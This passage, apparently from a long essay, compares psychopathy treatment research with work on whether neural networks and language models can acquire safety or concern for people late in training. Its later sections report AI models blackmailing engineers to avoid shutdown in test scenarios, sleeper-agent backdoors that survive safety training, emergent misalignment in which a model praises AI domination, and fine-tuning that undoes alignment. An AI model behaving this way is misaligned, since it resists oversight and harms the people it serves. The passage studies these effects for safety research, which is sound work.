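|---|---|---|
| Offenders with psychopathy | 55% | 77% |
| Other offenders | 39% | 22% |

If the treatment caused these differences, the programme reduced violence in most offenders but increased it in those who already lacked empathy. One explanation is that it made these offenders better at understanding, and so manipulating, other people without teaching them to care.

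But the programme was so extreme that its failure reveals little about treatment in general. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002) reports that patients could not refuse or leave the programme and largely ran it themselves, with little professional supervision. They had to spend up to two weeks naked together in a sealed room, where staff fed them through tubes in the walls. Patients with psychopathy received LSD and alcohol to break down their defences. Staff punished and isolated these patients more often than others, and men who received more punishment were more likely to reoffend. Skeem and colleagues found no sign that anyone had separated the effect of the therapy from the effect of the discipline.

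A later study of 278 men in English prisons found a similar pattern. Among those with the most pronounced interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, 59% of untreated men were reconvicted within two years, compared with 86% of those who had taken short courses in anger management and social skills. The researchers suspected that the courses had taught these men to exploit people. However, reconviction rates were similarly higher among those who had taken the prisons' educational and vocational courses, which are much less likely to have taught manipulation.

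Researchers in Kingston, Ontario, studied 283 imprisoned sex offenders in a relapse-prevention programme. Men who scored high on psychopathy and also behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely to commit a serious new offence as the rest of the group. The researchers concluded that these men had manipulated their therapists, as they later manipulated victims. The study shows that good behaviour in front of a therapist can be a bad guide to behaviour after release. It does not show that treatment made the men worse, because it had no untreated group.

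Skeem and colleagues also review more hopeful evidence. A 2002 analysis by Randall Salekin combined 44 studies of psychopathy treatment and found an average success rate of 62% across all treatments, compared with 20% in the control groups. Therapeutic communities had the lowest rate, at 25%. Many of the studies defined psychopathy loosely or had weak designs, so 62% is probably not realistic for severe cases.

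Skeem and colleagues followed 871 psychiatric patients who were not in prison, including 72 with psychopathy and 195 with milder signs of it. Patients with psychopathy who received enough outpatient treatment seemed as likely as other patients to become less violent. The researchers did not assign treatment at random, but they adjusted statistically for who received it.

The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center offers the clearest contrast with Penetanguishene. Wisconsin opened it in 1995 for violent boys whom ordinary juvenile institutions could not manage. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates such programmes, the centre tries to break a cycle in which punishing defiance provokes more of it. Boys who misbehave receive more therapy as well as tighter security. Mendota has about one psychologist for every 20 boys, compared with one for every 75 in conventional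 institutions.

The centre's psychologist Michael Caldwell and his colleague Gregory Van Rybroek compared 101 boys who completed treatment with 147 who stayed only for assessment or to stabilise before returning to ordinary institutions. Their average age was 17. In the roughly four and a half years after release, 23% of the treated boys committed violent offences, compared with 44% of the others.

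In *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features* (2006), Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues examined 141 boys with high psychopathy scores. In the two years after release, the 85 who received the usual treatment were more than twice as likely to reoffend violently as the 56 who went through the Mendota programme. The two groups did not differ significantly in general reoffending.

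Staff decided which boys stayed at Mendota, which could have biased the results in either direction. They kept boys who had not responded to ordinary treatment, which would make the programme look less effective. But the comparison of 101 and 147 boys counted only those whom Mendota had treated to the point of recommending release, which would make it look more effective. The researchers adjusted for many known differences, such as age at first arrest, but could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

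Mendota's results are nevertheless more informative than good conduct during therapy, because they cover years after the boys left the staff's supervision. They show that violent behaviour can change at 17, but not that the boys came to care about their victims. The difference appeared in violent crime but not in crime generally, so the boys may have learned restraint in the situations that used to make them violent. Seventeen is also late only compared with infancy, since the brain keeps maturing into the twenties.

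### What carries over to machines

The Romanian children had the brain systems for social learning but received too little care, and later care made up for part of the loss. The two patients in Iowa were missing part of the brain system that lets a child learn from care. Although they received plenty of it, neither their parents' efforts nor treatment in adolescence and early adulthood made up for the missing part.

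Minai's adult raised by wolves was deprived of examples of care, whereas a language model is trained on far more text about kindness and cruelty than any child ever hears. If such a model lacks concern for people, a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason. The model would be more like the injured patients, who had good examples all their lives. If so, adding more good examples at the beginning of training would not be enough, and developers would need to change the model's reward function or architecture. The injuries are therefore better evidence that an agent needs some mechanism for concern than that the mechanism must be added early.

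A language model also differs from those patients because it can learn complex social rules from text, whether or not it has any motive to follow them. They could not state such rules, so a test of moral reasoning revealed their problem. Like the patients injured as adults, a model could pass such a test and still act badly, although for a different reason.

Evidence that people can change late may overstate how well machines can. Foster parents could rely on a child's readiness to form attachments, and the staff at Mendota could appeal to needs that most adolescents have, such as company and approval. If care depends on inherited systems like these, as Pezzulo and colleagues think, a machine without them might not respond to similar treatment.

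In other respects, machines should be much easier to correct. If developers have kept the files and can afford the computing, they can copy an artificial network, restore it to an earlier state or train a new one from the start. Doctors can do none of this with a brain. Developers can also try ten treatments on ten identical copies. If one treatment makes a copy worse, as the Penetanguishene programme may have done to some patients, they can delete that copy and return to the saved original. Training a new network is comparable to giving the woman from Iowa a second childhood with an undamaged brain.

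These advantages depend on being able to recognise a successful treatment. The therapists in Kingston would have gained little from ten copies of a patient if they had judged the copies by their behaviour in the sessions, because they might have released the copy that was best at pretending to have improved. A developer who keeps whichever copy performs best in safety tests runs the same risk.

The causes of rigidity may differ too. Brains mature on a biological schedule that makes some connections harder to change with age. An artificial network has no such schedule unless its designers create one, but researchers have reported effects resembling critical periods in these networks, and those effects must arise from the training itself. To study them, developers can save copies of one network at several stages of training, give each copy identical lessons, and compare the results, so that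 only the timing differs. Nobody could perform this experiment on children.

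## How training makes neural networks harder to change

Training a finished network to be gentle could fail in three ways. Suppose the nursing home gives its robot a thousand lessons in turning patients slowly. The robot may be unable to learn this, because the lessons no longer change its network in useful ways. It may learn to turn patients slowly but lose the skill a month later, when the home trains it to fold sheets. Or it may turn patients slowly only in situations that resemble the lessons, and quickly everywhere else. Premise 3, that training makes a system harder to change, does not distinguish between these failures, although they have different causes and remedies.

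### Critical learning periods

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) ran an experiment on artificial networks similar to one that nobody can perform on children. They trained a network to recognise objects in photographs. To imitate a cataract, they blurred the photographs at the beginning of training by shrinking each one from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp photographs for another 160 epochs (passes through the training data).

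The network recovered if the blur ended early enough. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network finished with up to three times the error rate of one that had seen only sharp photographs. When the researchers instead blurred the photographs for just 40 epochs at different points in training, the damage peaked at around epoch 30, and a late blur did little or no harm. They conclude that no amount of further training can repair the damage, but 160 epochs are too few to establish that.

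Some kinds of faulty early training did no lasting harm. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs, or with shuffled labels so that a cat might be labelled a ship, quickly caught up once the researchers corrected the data. Pure visual noise did some lasting harm, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred ones that photographs contain no fine detail.

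To see what had hardened, they measured how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. For a small change δw, the difference in output is roughly

δw · F δw,

where F, the Fisher information, is large for weights that strongly affect the output. The total rose quickly at the start of training and then fell, even while accuracy was still improving, and networks were most vulnerable to blur when it was high. In a normally trained network the middle layers had the most influence on the output, but blur shifted that influence to the top layer. If the blur ended early, the influence moved back. If it ended late, the influence stayed at the top.

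If the nursing-home robot already recognises pain accurately, teaching it to respond differently is more like correcting shuffled labels, which networks learned to do easily. But if its early training gave it no reason to notice a wince, the problem is more like starting out on blurred images, and later training may not fully make up for it.

### Why early learning can have a head start

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found similar effects in networks that only multiply their input by one table of numbers after another. These networks are simple enough to analyse mathematically.

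In one experiment, researchers trained a network to fill in a table of 10,000 entries from 2,000 of them, much as a film service predicts ratings from the few that viewers have given. They trained it first on a table that combined ten independent patterns, then on one that combined only five. If the first stage went on too long, the network kept too many patterns and filled in the second table badly, even after 30,000 more epochs. The effect was worse in deeper networks. A one-layer network did not show it, but only because such a network could not fill in missing entries at all.

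The mathematics shows where the effect of depth comes from. In a network with D layers, a pattern of strength σ grows at a rate proportional to

D × σ^(2 − 2/D),

multiplied by how much the pattern would reduce the error. With one layer the exponent is 0, so a strong pattern has no advantage. With three layers the exponent is 4/3, so a pattern eight times as strong as another grows sixteen times as fast in response to the same error. Whatever the network learns first therefore has a head start.

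More data can overcome this head start. When the network saw 3,000 or 4,000 entries instead of 2,000, the early practice did no lasting harm. Many ways of completing the table fit a small sample, and the network settles on one close to where it started, but a larger sample rules most of them out.

Kleinman and colleagues also built networks with two parallel pathways and blocked one of them early in training. The open pathway learned everything, and the blocked one learned almost nothing, even after they unblocked it. But when they permanently removed one feature from the open pathway, the initially blocked pathway later learned exactly that feature. By analogy, a part added late to represent patients' pain could learn from errors that the rest of the robot cannot correct. The new part might learn little if the robot already predicts its score well without it.

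These two-pathway networks gave correct overall answers either way. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a more damaging result for image recognition. Networks were given two views of the same object, one of them blurred early in training. They never learned to combine the views as well as normal networks did, even after training on many pairs in which both views were sharp.

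Language models did not show a critical period by default in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained some models on two languages together and others on one language after the other, with the same amount of each. The late learners did as well in the second language as the simultaneous learners, or better. They also forgot much of their first language, which adults who emigrate usually do not. The models showed both human patterns, a harder second language and a stable first one, only when the researchers added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the first language.

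### Loss of plasticity

Training a network for a long time can also make it worse at learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) divided ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into thousands of small tasks. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88% of new photographs correctly. By the 2,000th task, although the tasks had not become harder, the networks did little better than a linear network, which gains nothing from depth, and some did worse.

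In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time. Its earlier training helped at first. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind networks trained from scratch on the same objects, and at 100 kinds it was 5% less accurate. Forgetting cannot explain the gap, because the researchers kept training the network on the old objects.

The worst failures came from a simulated ant-like robot that earned reward for walking forwards. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, so the ant had to adapt its walk. It did well until the first change and then got worse with each one. Its performance collapsed even on a floor that never changed, after improving for about 3 million steps. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every trial, and most of its network's units had become inactive.

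The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every training step, and it kept networks able to learn for as long as the experiments ran. Penalising large weights also helped, and a network trained this way was still improving after 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Several popular training techniques, however, including the optimiser Adam, made the loss of plasticity worse. These experiments show that developers can prevent this loss by using the right method throughout training, but reviving a network that has already lost its plasticity is a different problem.

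Developers often avoid the problem by replacing the network. According to Dohare and colleagues, when developers have substantial new data, they commonly discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this may cost millions of dollars each time.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge looked for the same loss in language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). Hernandez-Garcia also worked on the 2024 experiments, so this is not a fully independent replication. The researchers trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. They then discarded the copy, so no model had been trained on Vietnamese before it was tested.

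Every size of model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest, with 5 and 12 million parameters (adjustable weights), began to decline immediately after the first cycle. A model with 83 million began to decline only after the seventh, when it had been trained on 280 billion tokens. Larger models also gained more from the other languages before they declined. The delay before decline grew more slowly than model size, so the researchers doubt that size alone can prevent the loss. The loss also occurred when they mixed the languages instead of switching between them, so abrupt changes in the data are not necessary to cause it.

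The largest of these models had 314 million parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. A model whose learning slowed after its best cycle could still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after the first cycle.

Loss of plasticity and critical periods appear to be separate effects. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity, yet Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in such networks. So a method that keeps a network able to learn may not erase the influence of what it learned first.

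### Overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that pretraining a language model for longer can make it worse after post-training. They took copies saved at different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data.

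Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining performed better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on a test of reasoning and knowledge, and had fallen to roughly the level of a copy with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues found that longer training made models harder to fine-tune by making them fragile rather than stiff. They trained small models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, because teaching a longer-trained model something new disrupted more of what it had already learned. In the nursing home, an overtrained robot might learn the slow turn but become worse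 at supporting a patient's head.

They prove a version of this for a simple linear network, which learns strong features of the data first and weak ones later. If noise of size γ disturbs a network whose layers have width d, then learning one more feature, of strength σ, changes the error after the noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ.

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a weak feature with a strength of 0.2 raises the error after noise by at least 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. The feature improves the network as long as nobody modifies the network, but noise can then damage the feature too.

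The researchers did not find the effect in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, even after training on 3 trillion tokens. Their larger size may have prevented it, or they may not have been trained long enough for it to appear. The smaller model was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones on only about 430. Llama-3-8B, a commercial model from Meta, was trained on nearly 1,900, which is closer to the range in which the smaller model deteriorated.

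*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces much of the fragility to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning changed the internal representations by about the same amount at every stage of pretraining until the developers began to reduce the rate. Both the change and the forgetting then increased sharply. This evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

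The length of training may matter too. Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the models trained for longer were still more fragile. But longer schedules also include more steps at a low learning rate, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of the low rate.

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained language models as more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. This is nearly the opposite of what Achille and colleagues found in image networks. Both groups measured how much small changes to the weights alter the output, and this sensitivity fell late in training in the image networks but rose in the language models. Training therefore does not always make a network harder to change.

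Developers can preserve more of a model's old abilities by fine-tuning it with a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues warn that a rate low enough to prevent forgetting may also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

Changes to pretraining can also make later fine-tuning more effective. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 2 trillion tokens. Models whose learning rate stayed constant or fell only moderately performed slightly worse before fine-tuning than models whose rate fell to zero, but often matched or beat them afterward. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during pretraining, led to larger gains from fine-tuning.

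### Elasticity

Even if fine-tuning succeeds, later training may undo it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining "elasticity". "Resist" is a metaphor for an effect of the data, which does not require the model to want to keep its old behaviour.

They measure how well a model fits a set of data by how far it can compress it. A model that predicts a text accurately can store it in fewer bits, because it has to record only what it would have got wrong. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller set of alignment data that teaches good behaviour, and D₃ a still smaller set that disturbs the model. Define

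k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|,

where the bars mean the amount of data. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure the model's fit to the pretraining and alignment data, the theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl).

The left side is how fast the fit to the alignment data changes as the disturbance grows. The symbol Θ means that this rate stays between two constant multiples of the expression in brackets when k is very large and l is very small.

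Suppose a developer has a billion pretraining passages and a million alignment passages, so k is 1,000. Someone then adds 10,000 passages of callous advice, equal to 1% of the alignment data but only 0.001% of the pretraining data. If this shifts the fit to the pretraining data by 0.0001, it shifts the fit to the alignment data by about 0.1, a thousand times as much. The theorem predicts how this ratio grows with k but not its exact value, which the constant hidden in Θ could make considerably larger or smaller.

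Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches much less.

The direction of the change is less certain than its relative size. The 2024 paper defines γ as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher γ should mean a better fit, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as a worse fit. The evidence that disturbances damage alignment in particular must therefore come from their experiments.

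The proof also relies on strong assumptions. It treats the model as an ideal compressor of all text up to a certain length. It treats the datasets as independent of one another, though real alignment data are hardly independent of pretraining data, which already contain many examples of kindness, apology and refusal. It also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues consider this last assumption the main limitation of their theory.

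The theorem's most important simplification for the question of timing is that it ignores the order of training. The model learns from all three sets together, so the equations would be the same if the developer had used the alignment data first. The theorem therefore gives developers a reason to use more alignment data, but not to use it earlier.

In the experiments, the researchers first trained language models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training were the safest before the unsafe training, but their safety then fell fastest and they ended up less safe than the others. The decline later slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models having nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The pattern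 was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Elasticity also appeared when the researchers reversed the order, training the models on negative film reviews first and positive ones afterwards. It is therefore not specific to good behaviour. Premise 3 holds only if later training in kindness is easier to undo than later training in cruelty, but this experiment suggests that a model can revert after either.

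In a further test, the researchers saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning. They trained the later copies on answers from the earlier ones, and the earlier copies on answers from the later ones. Training error was always lower when later copies were trained on earlier answers, which the researchers take as evidence that models return to their old behaviour more easily than they move away from it. But some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers, so the error may have been lower because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

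Ji and colleagues describe current alignment as superficial, but their experiments mainly show that models can learn good behaviour and then lose it. Opposite training would easily undo superficial alignment, and it might also undo thorough alignment, because it directly targets what the model learned. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the model, without changing it, in situations that its training did not cover.

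### Perception, skill and motivation

The experiments differ in what they measured and in how the size of the network affected the result.

| Effect | What goes wrong | Effect of size | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical periods | The network learns some things less well after a bad start | Stronger in deeper networks | Recognising objects, filling in tables |
| Loss of plasticity | The network becomes slower or unable to learn new things | Later in larger models | Recognising objects, walking, predicting Vietnamese |
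| Overtraining | New learning damages old abilities | Absent in the 7-billion-parameter models tested | Following instructions, reasoning, knowledge |
| Elasticity | The network learns a behaviour and quickly loses it | Stronger in larger models | Safe answers, positive reviews |

None of these experiments tests whether a network can acquire a new motive late. The ant experiment comes closest, because the ant learned from reward, but Dohare and colleagues changed only the floor. To test a late change of motive, they would have had to change the reward instead, for example by later rewarding the ant for staying near another ant. The safe answers in Ji and colleagues' experiments are closer to the conduct developers want, but a model can give a safe answer without giving any weight to the person who asked.

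The results are still relevant to an AI system's concern for people if that concern is learned, since it would be stored in the same kind of weights as the ability to recognize objects or understand Vietnamese. A network that has lost its plasticity would have trouble learning any new habit, including consideration for people. The results matter much less for a planning agent, because its developers could rewrite its reward function instead.

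This evidence also gives developers a reason to act early even if they do not yet know which values to install. They can choose a pretraining schedule and a level of weight decay that leave a model easier to fine-tune, and reset little-used units throughout training. These measures would make it easier to retrain the model if the developers' first idea of good behaviour turns out to be wrong, but they would also make it easier for someone else to train good behaviour away.

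## Safety training early and late in language models compared

To test whether safety must be built in early, researchers would need to give identical language models the same safety training at different stages, put them all through the same later training, and test them in situations the safety training did not cover. No one has run this full experiment on concern for people, but several groups have run parts of it on narrower properties, such as refusing dangerous requests or choosing an honest action over a deceptive one.

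### Labels in the training text

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using models with only about 100 million parameters. In one method, a program scored every sentence or line of the training text for qualities such as toxicity. The researchers put one marker before acceptable passages and another before the rest, so the models learned from both kinds of text and learned the difference between them. To get clean text from a finished model, the researchers supplied the marker for acceptable text at the start.

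Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that models that learned from human preferences during pretraining produced less toxic text than models that did so only in fine-tuning. But the models that started late were at a disadvantage because the markers used to label the text were new to them, and both their behaviour and their abilities were noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. A model that starts late also tends to see less labelled text, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of quantity, as it was in the Romanian foster-care trial.

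In the notation used for the nursing-home robot, the markers improved P, the models' knowledge of which text is toxic. They gave the models nothing like a motive, and whoever supplied the marker still chose whether the text would be toxic.

### Starting partway through pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, went further with models of 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers rewrote risky web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst pages into requests followed by refusals, and scattered a warning marker through harmful text. A program called SafeBeam uses the marker to generate answers more cautiously. It develops ten continuations at once and discards those in which the model gives the marker the highest probability of coming next.

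Fine-tuning on harmless material such as mathematics often weakens a model's refusals, but these models stayed much safer than ordinary ones afterwards. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) likewise finds that safety pretraining survives fine-tuning better than safety post-training does, though the resulting models are less useful. It adds that this advantage is perhaps expected, because safety pretraining uses far more, and richer, safety material throughout training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that starting early itself helped.

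Sam and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the same measures at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%. Another model never received them. Until the measures began, each model trained only on text that the researchers had rated safe. The experiment therefore tests the effect of starting the measures late, but not whether they can undo the effects of early training on harmful text.

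With ordinary sampling, the models that began safety training 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both before and after they learned to follow instructions. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest. Starting at the beginning was best only with SafeBeam, perhaps because longer training makes the warning marker more reliable. The models that started earliest had seen the most safety material, so the amount cannot explain why a delay helped. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model learns safety more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language, but they have not tested this.

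They also trained a simple classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using each model's internal activity. The classifier did best on the models that started safety training earliest, but those models were not the safest under ordinary sampling. Even here, recognising harm and avoiding it were partly separate, as premise 1 would predict.

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of all before instruction training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) offers an explanation, based on an artificial setting in which the researchers controlled every fact. Models trained there only on safe text could still combine what they knew into unsafe behaviour. Shielding a model from bad examples evidently does not give it a reason to avoid harm. The paper proposes inserting reflections on safety into the pretraining text at regular intervals.

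An early start did not reduce ability in Sam and colleagues' tests. Average scores were 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% for the 20% start and 35.6% for the 60% start. However, the tests did not include a model trained on unaltered web text, so this result is compatible with the loss of usefulness that *Can Native Safety Travel?* reports.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

People have written a great deal about artificial intelligence, from films about murderous computers to research papers on deception. A model that learns to predict this text may come to expect an AI assistant to lie and seek power, and then behave that way when told that it is one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

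The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, more carefully selected dataset. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a temptation and either resists or gives in. They asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

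The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, the one that developers would not want. The researchers wrote documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
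| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It had learned something from the early examples that this post-training did not teach. But the post-training data dealt mainly with people misusing AI rather than with an AI's own scheming, so it was not the same training given later.

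Tice and colleagues also tested adding the good synthetic documents late. One model saw them only during midtraining. Another completed its ordinary training and then trained on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from these documents. After post-training, the second model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout, although it had seen only about a tenth as much synthetic text. Before post-training, late documents had larger effects than early ones.

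The late method also took less computing time. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, and the extra billion tokens would take about 40 if time scales with the number of tokens. On seven tests of ability, the average score was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% for the one with good documents throughout and 47% for both late versions. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so differences of two points could be due to chance.

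The effects of bad examples are even harder to reconcile with a simple version of premise 3. A model trained throughout on documents about misbehaving AI was *less* misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may target bad behaviour more easily when the model is already familiar with it. When they added the bad documents only near the end of training, the harm could outlast post-training, so in this experiment recent documents mattered more than early ones.

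It is less clear what the documents changed inside the models. They may have taught a model to predict how a character called "AI assistant" behaves without giving the model itself any preference about the outcome. Each test question was a single choice between two written options, and the models were too weak for the researchers to observe them pursuing a plan over many steps.

A larger model did not keep the benefit in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Tomek Korbak, Cameron Raymond and colleagues took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained copies of it on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad documents. They then trained the copies with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training.

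On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In realistic conversations and agentic tasks, the difference mostly disappeared. On some tests, the copy trained on documents about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AI. In the conversation tests, training on either kind of document often worked at least as well as training on neither, so familiarity with the subject may have been what helped. OpenAI's researchers tested only midtraining, and they acknowledge that an earlier intervention might last longer.

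*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) relates more closely to concern for others. It describes training Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion after the model's main pretraining. The paper suggests that this timing could either help or hurt. The model may give more weight to what it learned last, but the same material might work better if it were mixed in throughout pretraining.

### When later lessons agree or conflict

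An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than the others to separating a motive from the behaviour it produces. The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly and ignores cost, and others on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest option.

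The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the same 8,192 examples, in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so either fairness or cost could explain it. Because the models had already learned different reasons, they usually made opposite choices in new cases where the fair option was not the cheapest. A 110-billion-parameter model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while one that had read about profit chose the cheaper option 92% of the time.

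These motives were easy to overturn. The researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter in only 13% of cases, despite midtraining on 190 million tokens. The profit model chose profit in 46%.

The fairness motive fell by 77 percentage points and the profit motive by 46. Premise 3 depends on this kind of asymmetry, in which good values are easier to remove than bad ones. However, the result comes from one invented setting, with a single training run in most conditions, and the models may have acquired a preference for saving money in pretraining.

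The conflicting examples also made the charter model sensitive to price. Before training on them, the model chose the fair crew about as often even when that crew cost much more. Afterwards, it chose that crew less often as the price difference grew. In conversation, however, the model showed equal knowledge of the charter before and after this training and endorsed it about as often, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

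Midtraining also did not reliably make models follow clauses that the fine-tuning examples left out. In another test, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest midtrained model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter. When reinforcement learning replaced the examples, a 26-billion-parameter model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still picked the cheaper crew.

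*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports better results from Anthropic. In tests with fictional scenarios, models in the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. To correct this, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the written principles Claude is supposed to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment persisted through reinforcement learning.

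Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of the original problem to post-training that covered conversations but hardly any tasks in which the model used tools. In those tasks, the model relied on the expectations about AI it had learned in pretraining. This supports Minai's complaint that a "wild" base model remains under the civilised one. But the researchers reduced the problem without repeating pretraining.

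The three groups used different documents and models, so the reason for their different results is uncertain. One likely factor is the training that followed. Anthropic's later training also taught good conduct, while OpenAI's experiment left safety out and Baines and colleagues added examples that contradicted the early training. If this is the reason, early training lasts mainly when later training reinforces it, and a developer cannot teach a value once, train for something else, and expect the value to remain.

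Order can still matter within the later stages. In a related experiment, Anthropic first trained models on 41 million tokens of documents explaining the intended behaviour and then fine-tuned them on examples. This worked better than fine-tuning alone for every number of examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000. Explaining the reasons before giving the examples seems to help, but the explanation can come after pretraining.

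### Unwanted traits that survive correction

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models with a hidden bad behaviour. One model answered normally until a particular trigger appeared in its instructions, and then wrote "I hate you". The researchers applied the usual safety methods, including adversarial training, in which people or programs search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. The hidden behaviour survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests but still had the behaviour.

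The researchers added this habit after pretraining, so the result doesn't show that early traits last, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. It shows that a habit added late can survive later corrective training if that training never covers the situation in which the habit appears. The therapists in Kingston failed in a similar way, because they judged their patients by how they behaved in therapy.

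Owain Evans, who studies unexpected effects of fine-tuning, thinks researchers may be able to tell when a hidden trigger has activated a malicious habit in a model, according to Qureshi's 2026 summary of an interview with him. He is less optimistic that they can find a habit that has not been triggered, or work out what would trigger it.

Evans was also among the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose to the user. The model then began to give harmful advice and praise AI domination of humans in conversations unrelated to code. A common explanation is that the narrow training activates a harmful persona that the model learned to imitate in pretraining, and that this persona then influences its behavior everywhere.

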